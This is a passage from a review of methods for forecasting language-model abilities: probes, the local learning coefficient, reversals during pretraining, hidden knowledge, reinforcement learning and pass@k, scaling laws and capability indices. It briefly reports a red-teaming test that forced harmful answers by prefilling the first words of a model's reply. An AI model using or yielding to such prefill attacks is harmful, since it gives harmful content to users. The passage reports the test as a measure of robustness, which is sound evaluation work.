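| Pythia-1B | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The probe's score is already at its maximum at step 1,000, so it cannot predict when a change will come tens of thousands of steps later. It also cannot distinguish Pythia-2.8B, which ends at 0.97, from Pythia-1B, which ends at 0.71. These limits count against Xun's conclusion that probes are well suited to early warning. The model's own answer scores, which need no probe, are a better guide to its progress. Without a checkpoint before step 1,000, we also cannot tell whether the probe would have done as well on an untrained model.

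The strength of the representation may be more informative than the probe's accuracy. Xun measured the typical size of the activations along the probe's direction. Between the first and last checkpoints, this size grew 3-fold in Pythia-1B, the weakest of the four models in the table, and 38- to 57-fold in the other three. This evidence is tentative because it comes from only four models, and activations may have grown in every direction. Xun uses the measurement to explain why edits failed, not to forecast.

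Xun edited the activations by adding the probe's direction and checked whether this raised the right answer's score more than adding random directions did. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random edits. Four of the other five edits made the answers worse, all at checkpoints within the first 2,000 training steps. The fifth improved the answers, in Pythia-12B at step 8,000, but editing that model had no clear effect at the next checkpoint. With 48 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two results this large, so the five exceptions are weak evidence that the probe's direction affects the answers.

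Xun describes this pattern as representations becoming readable before they become causal. The results support the first stage, but the edits showed no lasting causal effect even at the end of training, so the study never observed the second. In the two largest models, measurement noise (0.029 and 0.033) exceeded the largest effect at any model size (0.016), so small real effects could have gone unnoticed. A direction that is good for reading a property can also differ from the one the model uses, as Emneby and colleagues found for birth years. The null results are therefore evidence against an effect from steering along the probe's direction, but they do not show that the models ignored the information.

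An attempt to repeat the study on two OLMo-2 models gave results in the same direction but weaker.

### A weak signal and a shrinking set of questions

A probe that starts near chance has more room to show progress. Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, trained networks with 30 million weights on questions about an invented world. The questions follow a chain of relations from one entity to another and have 40 possible answers. One network received the questions as abstract symbols and another as English-like sentences.

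On sentences the network could not yet answer, a probe identified the right answer 5.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for chance and 4.8% for a baseline that used only the frequency of each answer. On symbols, the probe scored 10.2% and the baseline 4.6%. The network therefore contained some information about the answer before it could answer correctly, but for sentences the probe beat the baseline by less than one percentage point.

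The network's success on chains of four relations was no easier to predict from its behavior. It took 13,055 epochs to master chains of three relations in sentences, then only eight more to master chains of four. During the first stage, it never correctly answered more than 3 of 40 test questions with four relations, and at the end of that stage it got none right.

Lam-Muir wanted to track the probe's accuracy through that stage but found that the result would be uninterpretable. The probe applied only to questions the network could not yet answer, so questions left the set as the network learned them. Suppose probe accuracy is 20% on 50 questions and 4% on 50 others, for an average of 12%. If the network learns the first 50 and accuracy on the rest rises to 6%, the average falls to 6% even though the representation has improved. Tracking the same questions throughout would solve this, but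 none stayed unanswered for the whole stage. Even over short stretches of training, too few questions across the 40 answers stayed unanswered.

Any search for hidden knowledge that covers only the questions a model still gets wrong has the same problem. A forecaster could instead choose the questions in advance and keep probing the model on them after it learns the answers, but the probe would then detect some answers that the model already gives.

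### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient requires neither labeled answers nor knowledge of a mechanism. It describes how many ways there are to change a network's weights slightly without raising its loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Apart from a logarithmic factor, as ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. For a network with two weights, x and y, and a loss of x² + y², the settings within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is only x², y can change freely. The settings then form a strip whose area is proportional to √ε, and λ is 1/2. A lower coefficient means that more of the weights are redundant and the solution is in this sense simpler.

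Computing the volume directly is impossible for a large network. Researchers use an estimator associated with *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), which lets the weights wander near their current values and measures how much the average loss rises:

λ̂ = nβ (average loss nearby − current loss)

Here n is the number of training examples and β sets how strongly the wandering weights favor low loss.

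*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) followed the coefficient through the training of a language model with 3 million weights. Plateaus in its curve divided training into five stages. In the first stage, the model learned which tokens often follow each other, and in the second it learned common longer phrases. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. The researchers could not identify a major change in the fifth.

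These stages coincide with changes in behavior and structure, so they can be used to detect development but not to forecast it. The researchers located the plateaus on a smoothed curve, and a developer watching a live run would have to wait to see whether a flat stretch was a plateau. In Billa's smallest network, the coefficient peaked around step 400 and then declined steadily, with no distinct event before the network learned a task. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, likewise found that the coefficient tracks the onset of generalization in grokking.

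One plausible reason the coefficient gives so little warning is that it depends on how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. If a partly built mechanism does not yet affect the loss, changing its weights has no effect either, so those weights count as redundant. The coefficient also combines everything the model does, so one new ability may barely change it. Cullen and colleagues' theory explains which of two solutions that fit the training data is statistically favored, but the timing of the switch depends on the training process.

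Even the direction of the coefficient's change is ambiguous, since a fall can accompany better or worse generalization. In Cullen and colleagues' account of grokking, the coefficient falls as the network moves from memorizing to generalizing. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a small transformer to infer linear relations from examples in its input. Late in training, the coefficient fell while the transformer got better on typical inputs but worse on unusually large ones.

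### Abilities that come and go

Language models can also lose abilities during training. Howe reports that Pythia-70M partly lost induction, with the score for its induction heads falling from 0.93 to 0.36 by the time it had trained on 67 billion tokens. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found much faster reversals in the open model families OLMo3 and Apertus, which have up to 32 and 70 billion weights respectively.

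In one test, the prompt contains 32 solved sums whose answers run in order from 1 to 32, followed by 68 − 62. The right answer is 6, but continuing the pattern gives 33. OLMo3-32B was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The drop and recovery happened within about 40 billion tokens, or 2% of its training up to that point.

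Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the reversals. Ordinary benchmarks stayed stable over the same period, and the reversals remained when they scored probabilities instead of counting right answers. A single extra training step barely changed the results, even at a high learning rate. Averaging the weights of five successive checkpoints made the reversals smaller but did not remove them.

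At 2.19 trillion tokens, the model had probably kept its ability to do arithmetic but was temporarily copying the pattern instead of calculating. Other tests also suggest that a model can have information without reliably using it. OLMo3-32B could identify Hitler from a list of innocuous biographical facts about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onward. But its accuracy on further questions about him, such as his doctor's name, swung between 20% and 95% at neighboring checkpoints.

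Transfer also fluctuated between checkpoints. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities, then asked which city it was. Some checkpoints identified it far better than others. A forecaster who finds a good map at one checkpoint therefore can't assume that the next checkpoint will use its map equally well on a new task.

These reversals undermine the usual idea of lead time, which assumes that an ability arrives once and stays. Under Billa's rule, an ability counts as learned after three successful checkpoints in a row, even if it later collapses. Sparse checkpoints add to the problem. If a model passes a test at 70% of its checkpoints, in random order, a developer who keeps only three has a 34% chance of seeing three passes and a 3% chance of seeing no passes. For such abilities, forecasting the share of checkpoints that will succeed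 makes more sense than forecasting the date they will arrive.

The forecast may also depend on data the model has not yet been trained on. Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow methods compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training help determine which one wins. In a small experiment, they continued training one checkpoint on data from stretches that had favored either calculating or copying, and its behavior settled in the intended direction. When they used randomly chosen data instead, it kept switching between the two. Larger models generalized more often, but their behavior still reversed on harder tasks.

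RankMe did not reliably predict these swings. Wen and colleagues correlated it and several other internal measures with success across checkpoints, using the best layer for each of 14 datasets. The average correlations were between 0.35 and 0.56, but even a random measure reached 0.4 when its best layer was chosen. On one dataset, RankMe's correlation with success was 0.65 in one layer and −0.67 in another. In the first version of their study, from May 2026, Wen and colleagues wrote that these dynamics had made them more doubtful of simple phase-transition models.

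### An earlier checkpoint that generalized better

The swings also affected what the model learned after pretraining. Wen and colleagues used their behavioral tests to pick two checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that had generalized well and one at 4.9 trillion that had generalized poorly, and gave both the same further training.

After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one 29.8%. The researchers also gave the checkpoints general post-training that included some safety examples, then tried to force harmful answers by writing the first words of the model's answer. The earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of the time and the later one 21%. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final pretrained model and other nearby checkpoints, although further pretraining had improved performance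 on tasks similar to the post-training data.

The behavioral tests, which needed little compute and no access to activations, identified the better checkpoint before post-training began. A forecaster who assumed steady progress would have chosen the later, worse one. But the researchers deliberately chose two extreme checkpoints from one model, so the result does not show how well the tests would rank more typical ones.

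## Knowledge a probe can read but the model does not use

A capability overhang is ability or knowledge that a model has but does not show in its ordinary behavior. Probes seem well suited to finding one. Early in training they often read answers that the model does not yet give, and finished models show similar gaps. There are three possible explanations for such a gap, and each leads to a different forecast:

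- The model can already use the answer, and a cheap change such as a better prompt will release it. The ability could then appear at any time.
- The model can use the answer only after substantial further training.
- The probe worked out the answer itself, from information that the model had not combined. The gap then says nothing about what the model will do.

### Ranking answers from inside and outside

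Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method ranks plausible answers to a question about it:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

External scoring methods use only the model's output probabilities, while internal ones can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external method.

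One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The correct answer is Volvo Buses, since the B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same model name. The table gives the scores for four of the candidate answers with Google's Gemma-2-9B. For the second score, the researchers asked the model whether the answer was true.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it true | Linear probe |
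|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |

Two correct and two incorrect answers make four pairs. The probability of generating an answer ranks only one pair correctly, Volvo above BMW Group, so K is 0.25. The probability of calling an answer true also ranks only one pair correctly, Volvo Buses above BMW, since the tie between Volvo Buses and BMW Group doesn't count. The probe ranks all four pairs correctly, so K is 1. This is a modest kind of knowledge, since the probe gives even the best answer less than a 50% chance of being correct.

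The full study covered about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model answered correctly. The probe's K exceeded the best external method's by 57% for Gemma-2-9B, 14% for Llama-3-8B and 40% on average across three models, which implies about 49% for Mistral-7B. These are relative differences, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 counts as 40%. Llama's gap was small because an external method that needs no access to activations, asking the model whether an answer was true, worked well.

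### Answers that never appeared in 1,000 attempts

On 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though none of the model's 1,000 attempts was correct. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among them.

Repeated sampling would miss this knowledge, so a probe could give a forecaster new information in these cases. But the correct answer was the only candidate that the model had not generated, and the probe might have favored it for that reason. Adding wrong answers that the model had never generated would test this.

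A signal that an answer is wrong is weaker evidence of unused knowledge, because it may reflect only uncertainty, without any representation of the right answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) probed the tokens of models' answers. *Structured but Silent* (2026) summarizes their result as internal signals of error accompanying wrong answers. Signals of correctness can also transfer poorly between tasks, as Campos and colleagues found for code.

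### Probes that rely on surface clues

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows how easily a probe can seem to find hidden knowledge. The researchers had Qwen3-4B write conclusions to logical arguments and fitted a probe to predict which were correct. The probe's AUC was 0.82, but ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, gave an AUC of 0.95. The model's wrong conclusions were often fragments, which can be recognized from the text alone.

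They then gave models a conclusion and asked whether it followed from the premises. A probe on the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 0.96. It still scored 0.82 without the premises, which means much of its success came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. The premises mattered more when the false conclusions rearranged the words of the true ones, where the probe scored 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them.

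In a third task, the model read a list of moves on a grid and judged whether a proposed final position was correct. The task had no surface clues, because every false position was the true endpoint of some other path. The probe scored only 0.58 on paths of four to six moves. It scored 0.70 on paths of two or three moves, which suggests that the model could partly work out the short paths.

### A threshold in the wrong place

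Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed, although half the conclusions were false. The model answers "YES" whenever its margin, the score for "YES" minus the score for "NO", is above zero. Villuri and colleagues traced most of the failure to this threshold. Suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 5, 6 and 7, and three invalid ones have margins of 2, 3 and 4. The model says "YES" to all six, but raising the threshold from 0 to 4.5 would make every answer correct.

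The real margins had an AUC of 0.89. A new threshold, fitted on other arguments, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four solved examples in the prompt also raised it to 81%, mainly by centering the margins on zero, and letting the model reason at length raised it to 90%. The probe had therefore detected an ability that simple elicitation could bring out. But the output probabilities revealed this ability almost as well. The probe's AUC was higher than theirs by 0.076 for Qwen3-0.6B and by only 0.008 for Qwen3-8B.

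*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen2.5-7B separated hazardous from harmless medical cases with an AUC of 0.98, while the model's answers flagged only 45% of the hazards. The paper describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points, but AUC measures ranking and the share of hazards flagged depends on a threshold, so subtracting one from the other is misleading. The paper also reports that methods for editing the model's internals did not correct the errors, so being able to read the knowledge with a probe did not make it easy to get the model to use it.

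### Facts that a model recalls only after thinking

A behavioral test can also find unused knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when shown the original passage up to where the fact appears. It counted the fact as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. For instance, a model might be able to answer where Oasis played its first gig, but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

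GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26% to 34%. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would count as encoding 99% of the facts and knowing 66%.

The encoding test helped predict which facts thinking would recover. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most 20% of those that were not encoded.

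Some of the benefit comes from extra computation alone. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash with "Let me think" repeated, and accuracy on one set of factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Recalling related facts helped more. Neither of these studies used the models from *Inside-Out*, so they do not show that thinking would get those models to give the answers the probe ranked first.

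### An image model that responds to steering before prompts

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, followed an overhang through training. They trained an image generator on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked it for small blue circles, which it had never seen. At each checkpoint they tried three methods:

1. Give the model the ordinary description of a small blue circle.
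2. Steer the model by adding or subtracting the internal components for concepts such as "blue".
3. Exaggerate the color in the description, for example by asking for a stronger blue than the training images contained.

Steering and exaggeration worked in all five runs from about step 6,000. The ordinary description worked from about step 8,000 in some runs and never worked in others. Steering failed before step 6,000, so the added component must have relied on something the model had learned by then to produce the image.

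In the runs where the ordinary description eventually worked, steering gave about 2,000 steps of warning, a quarter of the training up to that point. In the other runs, steering wrongly predicted that the ordinary description would work, but it correctly showed what a determined user could obtain. Exaggerating the color worked just as early and didn't require access to activations.

The researchers also put the final model's component for processing descriptions into earlier checkpoints. If the final model responded to ordinary descriptions, the earlier checkpoints with this component did too, from about the point in training where steering began to work. The model could therefore already draw the image by then, but still had to learn to connect the description to that ability. A model trained on photographs of faces never produced women with hats from ordinary prompts in 2 million steps,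 but steering could make it do so.

### Pass@k and what reinforcement learning adds

Post-training is a larger test of the overhang claim. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began a dispute over whether this training adds reasoning ability or only makes existing ability more reliable.

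Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving it is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@100 is 99%. Reinforcement learning then raises the chance to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@100 falls to 50%.

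Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's successful attempts at 25 school problems it rarely solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k throughout.

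If this account is right, sampling a base model many times should reveal most of what reinforcement learning will release.

### The replies of 2026

Some later results support the account. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

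Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with the models they started from. One part of the gain, called reach, comes from problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse cases. Reach was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. When token limits were tight, most of the change came from whether the model finished within the limit. On one set of problems with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the starting models scored 44% and the trained models 68%. With about 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%. Raising the limit, a simple way to elicit existing ability, therefore improved the starting models' score more than training did at the shorter limit. However, all the starting models could already reason at length, so the study does not show what reinforcement learning adds to a plain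 base model.

Other results suggest that reinforcement learning can expand what a model solves:

- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that it raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when researchers applied it directly to a pretraining checkpoint. When they first fine-tuned the model on solutions to the same questions, it mainly raised pass@1.
- In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), some problems that the model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable, while others stopped being solvable.
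- *KARL* (2026) trained agents to search for information, and the trained model's best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in 16.

The last comparison could come out the same way even if training added no new ability. If training raised the chance of success on every problem from 10% to 60%, the trained model would succeed 84% of the time with two attempts, and the base model 81% of the time with 16. The paper's reports of solutions to previously unsolved problems are better evidence of new ability, though their strength also depends on how many attempts the base model had.

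Part of the dispute is therefore about the number of attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the base model could not succeed even with unlimited attempts. By this standard almost no ability is new, because a model that gives every token some probability would eventually produce any answer by chance.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives an example in which both sides are partly right. A problem has five steps, and training raises the chance of getting each step right from 30% to 70%. The chance of solving the whole problem rises from 0.3⁵, about 0.24%, to 0.7⁵, about 17%. In 256 attempts, the base model would have a 54% chance of never solving it, so the ability could easily look new after training. A forecaster who tested the steps separately would have seen that the base model could already do each one some of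 the time.

### Which answers training releases

The training method itself favors answers that the model sometimes produces. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe a common version in which the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. Training strengthens or weakens each attempt according to its advantage:

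advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

If every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With groups of eight attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, this happens 92% of the time.

In their experiments on five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. They then ran three rounds, each of which began by training the model on a stronger model's solutions to a small number of problems near the limit of its ability. Pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models. This small amount of teaching may have brought out abilities the models partly had or supplied methods they lacked. The base models' pass@256 could not have shown which problems would become solvable this way.

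Reinforcement learning can release facts as well as reasoning. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained models to answer factual questions without thinking and removed test questions about facts that appeared in training. Accuracy rose by about 27% in relative terms. Before training, they had sampled 128 answers to each question. Among questions that the model first got wrong, the number of correct samples predicted which ones training would fix:

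| Correct answers in 128 samples | Share fixed by training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

This is the most direct forecast of what knowledge post-training will bring out, and it uses only the model's outputs. It is least informative in the first row, because a fact with a 1% chance of appearing in each sample has a 28% chance of being absent from all 128. A probe might distinguish such facts from ones the model lacks. To test this, researchers could probe the questions with no correct samples before training, then compare the probe's rankings with the answers that training corrects.

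## Pretraining loss and benchmark trends as rival forecasts

Developers already use pretraining loss and benchmark scores to forecast what their models will be able to do. Both are easy to obtain, because training produces the loss anyway and benchmark results for most released models are public. Probing a model's internal representations takes more work, so it is worth doing only if it improves on these forecasts.

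### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version in 2022, after fitting it to more than 400 models:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from too few weights, and the third is the extra loss from too little data.

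DeepMind had already trained a large model called Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a smaller model, on more data.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

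Chinchilla did perform better than Gopher, answering 67.6% of the MMLU exam questions correctly compared with 60%. But the formula can't be used to predict that a difference of about 0.06 in loss would correspond to seven or eight points on an exam.

The formula also implies diminishing returns. Giving Chinchilla ten times as many weights and ten times as much data would lower its loss by 0.12, and another tenfold increase in both would lower it by only 0.06.

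Developers can forecast the loss of a large training run from much smaller ones. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

### From loss to a particular ability

To forecast an ability, a developer needs a second curve that converts loss into a score. Such curves are usually S-shaped. Suppose that on a test with four options per question, where guessing scores 25%, the true curve is

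score = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^((L − 0.80) / 0.02))

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reported in 2024 that models stay at chance on some tasks until their loss falls below a threshold. Suppose a model with a loss of 0.88 scores 26% on a test, one with 0.80 scores 62.5%, and one with 0.76 scores 91%. If the best existing model is at 0.88, its score looks like guessing. A developer could correctly predict that the next model's loss will be 0.76 and still not foresee that it will pass the test, because no existing score shows the loss at which scores start to rise. The threshold is easy to find once some models have crossed it, but by then it is too late to forecast the first crossing.

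Charlie Snell and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2024. They fine-tuned small models on the task itself, which makes the ability appear in weaker models. In the example, fine-tuning might move the middle of the curve from 0.80 to 0.88, so that the existing model scores 62.5%. They varied the amount of fine-tuning data to estimate where the curve would lie without any. In some cases, this method correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability.

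Yangjun Ruan and colleagues took another route the same year, which they called observational scaling laws. They extracted a few common factors from the benchmark scores of about 100 public models, without training any new ones. Within each model family, these factors rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation. Using the factors, they could predict models' performance on harder tasks from their scores on easier ones, including how well GPT-4 would do as an agent.

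Average loss can also hide a large change in a specific ability, and neither method fixes this. If an ability depends on one token in every thousand, and a model's probability for that token rises from 1% to 99%, the model goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding, but its average loss falls by only 0.0046. An internal measure aimed at that ability might show the change more clearly, which is the best reason to expect that probes could add information.

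### Capability indices

Later work has gone further than Ruan and colleagues and reduced a model's benchmark results to a single number. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes the method for a mathematics index on a comparable scale. It borrows a model from educational testing:

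P(model i answers question j correctly) = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The model's ability is θ, the question's difficulty is b, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1 and b = 0, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 answer correctly 50%, 73% and 88% of the time. On a harder question with b = 3, the same models answer correctly 5%, 12% and 27% of the time. Epoch AI then rescales ability so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

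The formula can forecast a model's result on a test the model has never taken, provided other models have taken that test. But if no model has ever answered a question correctly, the question's difficulty could be anything above a certain level. An index therefore forecasts general strength much better than it forecasts when a new capability will first appear.

Trends in such indices can also change slope. Epoch AI repeatedly fitted eight kinds of curve to past data on four measures of capability and checked the predictions for the following six months. Three measures had accelerated: the ECI, the mathematics index, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Two straight lines fitted these three best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models began with a jump and then rose two to three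 times as fast. The fourth measure, from a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, had not accelerated. Epoch AI cautions that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so apply reinforcement learning most easily.

Anyone extrapolating such a trend has to decide what caused the bend. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist separates the ECI by company and finds that the pace of improvement roughly doubled once at each of two developers, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. On this reading, the second bend occurred because reinforcement learning for reasoning reached Anthropic later. Others attribute it to AI agents that help with research. If they are right, further acceleration is more likely.

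A more basic objection, from *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, is that the size of an index point depends on modeling assumptions, much as it does with IQ, so a straight line on the index need not mean steady progress. Researchers also choose benchmarks with current models in mind, and two indices may change slope at the same time for that reason alone. Similarly, equal falls in loss need not bring equal gains in ability.

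### OpenAI's record of its own loss

Outsiders had little data on the loss of leading models until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most AI methods harness the intelligence of a single process, training a model to predict or, equivalently, compress a very large body of data. On this view, progress in prediction is the best guide to progress in AI. Pachocki wants developers to use loss to set shared safety limits, which they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

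The record gives log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that was excluded from the models' training data. Code is more predictable than most text, so these figures can't be compared with the losses of Gopher and Chinchilla.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values:

- GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91.
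- A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.
- OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68.

At a loss of 0.99 nats per token, the model assigns the correct token a geometric mean probability of 37%. That probability is 47% at a loss of 0.76 and 50% at 0.69.

The last item on the list is a forecast, but it is hard to score because it doesn't name the abilities. Howe's standard for small networks was to define the event before seeing the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). The mathematical results support his objection, since the figure of 0.76 became meaningful only after a model had produced those results.

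### A sevenfold acceleration and a possible backlog

Two days after OpenAI's post, the evaluation organization METR published an analysis of the record, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the models' losses, excluding an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. With steady growth in computation, a scaling law would predict that the decline slows.

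One explanation is that a backlog of research took effect at once. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said that a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, combined the results of two years of research. GPT-6.2 followed five to six months after Spud. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so gw thinks OpenAI had time to fix the old problems, apply ordinary human research and use the computing capacity it had accumulated. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but considers it the default explanation and faults METR for leaving it out.

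Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of explanation. The table shows how long the fall from 0.76 to 0.70, the start of OpenAI's window, would take at three rates. The middle rate spreads the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 over roughly four years, which may be reasonable if the recent speed partly corrects for the earlier delay.

| Assumed rate | Fall per year | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | 2.7 years |
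| Average since GPT-3.5 | about 0.06 | about 1 year |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | about 5 months |

If gw is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI systems now speed up pretraining research, the fall should continue or steepen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the losses plotted against training computation. This would help more than plotting them by date, because a scaling law relates loss to computation, and dates alone cannot show whether OpenAI found better methods or just used more computation.

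The measurement may also be at fault. Don't Worry About the Vase reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. The blog expresses doubt about Ord's explanation, but also points to the change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a passage has a total loss of 27. Split into 30 tokens, it has a loss of 0.90 per token, and split into 27 longer tokens it has a loss of 1.00, although the model predicts the passage equally well. If OpenAI did not correct for this change, the record could understate progress before 2026 and so exaggerate the acceleration.

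### Equal loss and unequal ability

Pretraining loss, even if measured perfectly, would not have reflected most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The jump in the ECI happened during those years. The improvement came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Neither affects the base model's loss, which is fixed before post-training begins.

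Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) makes this the first of three objections to limits based on loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, helped discover scaling laws for language models in 2020 and still considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength at the end of pretraining. Kaplan's reply includes Anthropic's own loss curve. The Japanese news site oaoage gives the curve's values in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), along with scores on AECI, a capability index related to the ECI.

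| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 133 |
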